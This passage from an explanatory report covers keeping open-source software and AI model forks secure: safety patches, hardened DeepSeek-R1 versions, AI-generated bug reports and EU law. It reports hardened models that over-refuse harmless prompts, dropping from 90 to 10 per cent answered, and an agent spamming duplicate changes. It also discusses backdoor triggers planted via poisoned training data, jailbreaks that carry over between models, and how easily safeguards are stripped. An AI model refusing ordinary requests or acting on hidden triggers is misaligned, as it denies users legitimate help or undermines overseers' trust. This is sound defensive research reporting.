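Few maintainers would do that work for every fix, so Han and Takahashi tried making a single patch for a family of models. They gave the base model harmful and harmless prompts, recorded the average difference in its internal activity between the two, and made a small change to the weights that strengthens this difference. Calculating the patch took one or two minutes on a single graphics card. They added it to models that other people had fine-tuned from the same base. Scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better.

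| | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses to help with cyberattacks | Answers harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuned and patched | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
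| Fine-tuned and patched | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |

On average, the patch more than restored the refusals that the Llama models had lost, but three of the eight models got worse overall. The averages also include one model that never had the original's safety training, and excluding it reduces the average loss from fine-tuning from 4.9 points to 3.1. In a test on larger Qwen models with 27 billion weights, the patch raised the score for refusing harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 7.6.

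The measurements are also rough, since the three AI models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22 per cent of them. Han and Takahashi did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model. They measured general knowledge but not the skills, such as coding, for which people had fine-tuned these models. Their results therefore suggest that a ready-made fix can work in a model someone else has fine-tuned, but not that the model keeps those skills.

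A vendor could also make a model safer without changing its weights. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put a short block of trained numbers in front of every prompt to steer the model towards the answers a safer model would give. For Llama 2, the block is only 0.003 per cent of the model's size, so a vendor could send it to customers as easily as a software update. The method made several older models less toxic and less biased. But the researchers trained each block for a particular model, so a customer who has fine-tuned that model might need a different block.

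### Hardened versions of DeepSeek-R1

Several groups have published safer versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate and warns that further fine-tuning could weaken it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained it from.

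In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hardened five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The team, from three Chinese universities and the company RealAI, gave R1 harmful requests and told it to refuse if it noticed a clear risk. They discarded any answer that wasn't a clear refusal and trained the smaller models on the remaining 15,000 answers. In the table, the harm scores run from 0 (safe) to 1, and the harmless prompts come from a test for excessive caution.

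| Model size (billions of weights) | Harm score, plain requests | Harm score, jailbreak attack | Average ability | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 37.6 → 37.4 | 78% → 18% |
| 7 | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 55.7 → 56.0 | 90% → 10% |
| 8 | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 54.1 → 55.1 | 91% → 57% |
| 14 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 66.4 → 68.7 | 94% → 75% |
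| 32 | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 69.7 → 70.3 | 94% → 79% |

The gain in safety is large, but the researchers call the rise in refusals of harmless prompts "slight", which is hard to accept for a model that went from answering 90 per cent of them to 10 per cent. The ability averages also include a truthfulness test, on which every hardened model improved. On the four maths, science and programming tests alone, four of the five models lost between 0.8 and 2 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.2. These losses are small, and the excessive caution is a much bigger drawback, especially in the smaller models.

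Hardening doesn't always make a model so cautious. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a hardened version of a 70-billion-weight model from the same DeepSeek series. Its rate of harmful answers on one test fell from 21.8 to 0.5 per cent, while its score for answering harmless prompts rose from 96.8 to 98 per cent. It lost a little accuracy on difficult science questions. The developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, rather than training on examples alone. Their model was also larger, so it is unclear whether the training method or the size made the difference.

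Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*, reports that it avoids politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime. Tech Edition's *Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model with stronger censorship tools* (2025) adds that the developers trained it on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and that DeepSeek was not directly involved. With software, a user could take the commit that blocks dangerous instructions and leave out the one that blocks political content, but in a set of weights the two changes are mixed together.

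It is unclear how many people use these versions instead of the originals. DeepSeek's later models don't seem to have benefited much from the hardening work. In *Security Stress Test*, Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research group FAR.AI and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Someone who hardened R1 would have to harden V4-Pro separately, since the two models are too different for the old changes to carry over.

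### What outsiders can repair

Outsiders could do all this work only because the weights were public. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, it can fix the model for every user at once, but nobody else can fix it if the company doesn't.

*Patcher* (2026) describes a repair that requires access to the weights. Someone must first notice and report a case in which a hidden trigger made the model misbehave, but a single case is enough. The method then identifies which words in the prompt acted as the trigger and trains the model to refuse when they appear, while keeping its other answers close to what they were. The attacks almost never worked after the repair. The method assumes that the attacker tampered only with the training examples, so it could miss a trigger planted by someone who controlled the whole training process.

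Operators can also put protection outside the model. According to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, the model becomes much safer when it runs with a separate risk-control system. People who download only the weights don't get that system, but they can add their own filter to check requests and answers. A filter is ordinary software, so its developers can publish a fix that works for both the base model and its derivatives. The filter will miss some attacks, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch it off.

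## Who maintains the fixes, who pays and who is responsible

Volunteers, foundations, companies and individual users all keep forks patched, and each arrangement can fail in a different way.

### Five ways to keep a fork patched

| Who does the work | Example | What it depends on | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Gentoo's hardened kernel | A few people's spare time | They burn out or lose the code they relied on |
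| A foundation | GrapheneOS | Donations or member companies | Donors lose interest |
| A company that needs the code | BoringSSL | The company's own products | The company changes its plans |
| A paid support service | Lightwell | Enough customers on the same versions | The seller drops a version |
| Each user | NanoClaw | The user's attention | The user stops merging fixes |

A foundation's backing doesn't guarantee that a project has paid maintainers. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts OpenOffice, relies on volunteers and has an income of $2.4 million, compared with the Linux Foundation's $292 million in 2024 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). Most people who use open-source software pay nothing towards it.

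A company that needs the code has money to fix flaws, but it has a strong reason to fix them only in the parts it uses. Outsiders who depend on BoringSSL, for example, have no say if Google deletes a function they need.

In paid support, a company charges customers for backporting fixes to old or abandoned versions. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched one such service, Lightwell, in May 2026, backed by $5 billion. According to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), it serves Red Hat's business customers whose versions of open-source packages are at risk, whether or not the original project is still active. There is clearly demand, as banks have told Chainguard, another company in this market, that AI models are finding flaws the banks aren't equipped to fix. But people who don't pay may get nothing, as happened to grsecurity's free users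 in 2017.

Many companies do the work themselves on private forks. Boysel and Lawson (2026), in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, surveyed organisations for the Linux Foundation in late 2025 and found that 45 per cent kept private forks. These organisations had 86 forks on average and spent 60 hours on each per release cycle, or 5,160 hours in total. Multiplying the two averages probably understates the total, because organisations with more forks also spent longer on each one:

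| Employees | Private forks | Hours per fork | Total hours per release cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 249 | 7 | 21 | 147 |
| 250 to 4,999 | 89 | 56 | 4,984 |
| More than 5,000 | 136 | 82 | 11,152 |

Even a small organisation therefore spends nearly a month of one person's time on each cycle. Among organisations with private forks, 37 per cent gave security patches or compliance as a reason for having them. The Linux Foundation has an interest in persuading companies to contribute to shared projects instead, and the survey measured the costs of private forks but not their benefits.

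### More reports than people can check

Maintainers now must also handle far more vulnerability reports. OpenSSL's team told Poireault that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. By 29 October 2026 the CVE catalogue had gained 88,601 entries that year, 125 per cent more than by the same date in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*.

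OpenClaw has added to the problem, because almost anyone can now set up an agent that searches projects for bugs and sends in reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), OpenSSF's technology chief, Christopher Robinson, says a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. Many of the senders can't answer the maintainers' questions.

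Vulnerability reports have improved, but good ones take longer to assess. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Stenberg described the project as overwhelmed by worthless AI reports in 2025, but by April 2026 these had stopped and good ones were arriving in growing numbers. In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each report takes hours to days of work. AI reports rarely include a fix, although writing one is usually quick once maintainers have confirmed the flaw.

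Proposed code changes have to be checked too. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, published that October. It found that:

- Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated. The estimate across all projects was about a quarter.
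- Burnout was the main worry about AI-assisted work on large projects, while smaller projects worried most about code quality.
- About a third of projects had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth banned them.
- Three-quarters of maintainers used AI tools to help check submissions.

The sample is small, and people who were fed up with AI submissions may have been more likely to respond. The category "low-quality or AI-generated" also includes good AI-written code, so the survey doesn't show how much of the work was wasted. It suggests large projects can't simply spread the extra work among more people, since they reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews.

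Some volunteers have responded by stopping for a while. The OpenJS Foundation's team that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in JavaScript projects suspended all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that no emergency occurred during the break. The team still published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total, despite closing for almost half the month. Such a break is reasonable for unpaid people, but forks that rely on the original project's notices have to wait for them.

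### Checking AI's findings before maintainers see them

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tested whether they could do the checking for maintainers. According to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, their pilot, Codename MDASH, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the process:

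1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model searched each project's code for flaws.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix, which took about two days per project.
4. They sent the maintainers a private report with the suggested fix.

The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. AutoGPT is an agent framework, and programmers use FastMCP to build tools for agents.

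The filtering saved a lot of time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a report normally took 30 minutes to an hour. At 30 minutes each, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 hours.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. Most users therefore still lacked most of the fixes, even though each report had included a suggested fix. A Netty maintainer said the difficulty was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

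OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced the programme of the same name in June. The programme, which later audited OpenClaw, also sends people to help with the fixes. Engineers from Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it. Participating projects get free access to some of OpenAI's products.

In the first week, Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and publicly proposed 64 changes, and maintainers had accepted 37 of them. Many of the changes were tests or general improvements rather than security fixes. It also filed 51 public bug reports, and maintainers had closed 19 of them with a fix. Maintainers who had time could act very fast. Those of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours.

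The projects included two forks, Valkey and freenginx. A developer of the web server nginx started freenginx in 2024 after a dispute with the company that owns nginx over how to handle security flaws. So a well-known fork can get this kind of help, but most forks are much less prominent. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research staff to the first round, which no company could do for thousands of small projects.

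Trail of Bits found that pyca/cryptography's written description of what counts as a security flaw greatly reduced false alarms from AI tools. Smaller forks can copy this relatively cheap method. Their maintainers could write a similar document themselves and ask anyone who searches their code with AI to give the model that document first.

### How often AI helps write the fix

AI is also helping to write the fixes. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 35,774 security advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed. They searched the affected projects' histories for commits that credited an AI tool, then checked whether an advisory cited any of those commits. Two researchers inspected the matches by hand and removed 29 advisories because the "Devin" in the credits was a person, not the AI agent of that name.

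They were left with 469 advisories. In 448 of them, a cited commit credited AI directly, most often Claude. In the other 21, the commit had only added instructions or settings for an AI tool. The share of all advisories has risen quickly:

| Period | Advisories with signs of AI involvement |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 1.0% |
| January to September 2026 | 4.1% |
| July to September 2026, by month | 6.4% to 9.9% |

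The true share is probably higher, because many developers don't credit AI, and some ways of merging code delete the credit. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one contributor in five never mentioned using AI. But an advisory may cite a test or a backport as well as the main fix, so AI may not have written the main fix. The study also didn't measure whether the AI-assisted fixes worked.

Segal and colleagues found that GitHub is taking longer to review security advisories, which affects every kind of fix. GitHub can automatically warn projects that use a vulnerable package only after its staff have reviewed the advisory, so fork maintainers who rely on these warnings now start work later. For advisories that projects published on GitHub, the median wait for review was 0.4 days between July 2022 and August 2025, but 6 days in a comparison group published mostly in 2026. GitHub had 10,492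 reviewed advisories from the first nine months of 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 from each of the three previous years.

### Cheaper forks or more work?

Some of this evidence suggests that AI will make forks easy to maintain. Bressers says that finding fixes missing from a release used to be very hard and is now very easy, and the same should be true for forks. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in about six months of 2025, and models have improved since then. Developers in the October survey said AI roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40 per cent, though about one in five said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

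Fork maintainers also have an advantage over the original project's maintainers, who must first work out which suspected flaws are real. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that this is now the bottleneck. When the original project publishes a fix, its maintainers have already done this work, so the fork's maintainers only have to check whether their code has the same flaw and whether the adapted fix works. This advantage is largest for forks that stay close to the original and smallest for reimplementations such as IronClaw.

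There is also evidence that AI will create work faster than people can do it. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* describes a programmer who left an AI coding agent running on two projects while on a cruise. The agent proposed more than 120 changes, which turned out to be about five changes submitted again and again. The problems it tried to fix were real, but none of its solutions was quite right. AI also makes it easier to start a fork, and each new fork needs somebody to review its changes.

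A rough calculation shows how AI's time savings and a rise in the number of fixes could balance. The average private fork takes 60 hours of work per release cycle. If AI saves 40 to 50 per cent of that time, the work falls to between 30 and 36 hours. But if the number of fixes also rises by 125 per cent, as the CVE total did, maintainers who only port fixes would need between 68 and 81 hours, more than before they had AI. If porting fixes is less than half of the work, the total stays below 60 hours. The CVE total covers all software, and the fixes for any one fork may grow much faster or slower.

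AI is therefore most likely to help forks that stay close to an actively maintained original and have someone to check and release fixes. It will do less for a fork whose maintainers have left, because an agent can propose a fix but nobody has the authority to publish it. Porting tools could have helped many of the fork maintainers who told Lefeuvre and colleagues that they lacked resources, but only if those maintainers still had time to check the results.

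### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market, wherever the seller is based. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) explains that a business counts as a manufacturer if it sells software under its own name or brand, even if the code is open source.

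Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines for an exploited flaw:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks.
2. It sends a fuller notice with a first assessment within 72 hours of learning about them.
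3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

The duty also covers products that were already on the market. It doesn't cover flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then generally have to support a product for at least five years, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This could be hard for companies that sell products built on OpenClaw, whose slower releases get fixes for little more than a month. But the act lets a seller fix only its newest version if customers can move to it at no extra cost. Companies that build on OpenClaw would have to keep adopting its new releases or backport the fixes themselves.

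Article 13 of the act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source component, to report it to whoever maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation too. This duty clearly covers a product that contains a complete OpenClaw release. It is less clear whether code that a hard fork inherited years ago still counts as someone else's component. Volunteers who maintain the original project don't have to tell forks about the fixes they write.

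The act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but don't sell it themselves. The OpenClaw Foundation probably fits this description. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a documented security policy from 11 December 2027. They must also cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop. They don't face administrative fines, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

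The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) mostly doesn't cover volunteers who give their software away. The European Commission says that publishing open-source software without making money from it is not a commercial activity, and that the act doesn't apply to people who only contribute code to someone else's project. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's July 2026 guidance confirms that freely available, non-commercial software is generally exempt. The guidance is not legally binding.

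### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models that agents use. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new model on the EU market has had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are among the most capable.

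Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission suggested in its July 2025 guidelines that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

Very few modifications come close to that threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Someone then hardens it with 15,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total. That is about the number of examples used to train RealSafe-R1. Training the same model takes about the same computing power per token each time, so the hardening would need more than 300,000 times as many tokens to reach a third of the computing power used in the original training.

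The rule spares people who make small improvements a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little training, so someone who does it on purpose also stays far below the threshold. Other laws may still apply to what that person does with the model.

### A volunteer fork and a company's fork

Suppose three volunteers publish a hardened fork of OpenClaw and a slightly fine-tuned model for it, both for free. A company sells a similar package to European customers, who install it on their own computers.

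| Duty | Volunteers | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws | None | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Fix flaws throughout the support period | None | From 11 December 2027 |
| Share fixes for components with their maintainers | None | From 11 December 2027 |
| Act as provider of the fine-tuned model | No, the change is too small | No, the change is too small |

The volunteers could lose their exemption if they started selling the fork. The company could avoid many of these duties by running the agent only on its own servers, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers software that customers install but generally not software they use remotely, as Addleshaw Goddard explains.

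If the company builds its product on the volunteers' fork, it becomes responsible to its customers for flaws in the volunteers' code and will have to fix them even if the volunteers have stopped maintaining it. That gives the company a good reason to pay the volunteers, though the act doesn't require it to. People who download the fork directly from the volunteers get no such protection. OpenClaw's MIT licence, which the fork would normally keep for the code it copied, disclaims all warranties.
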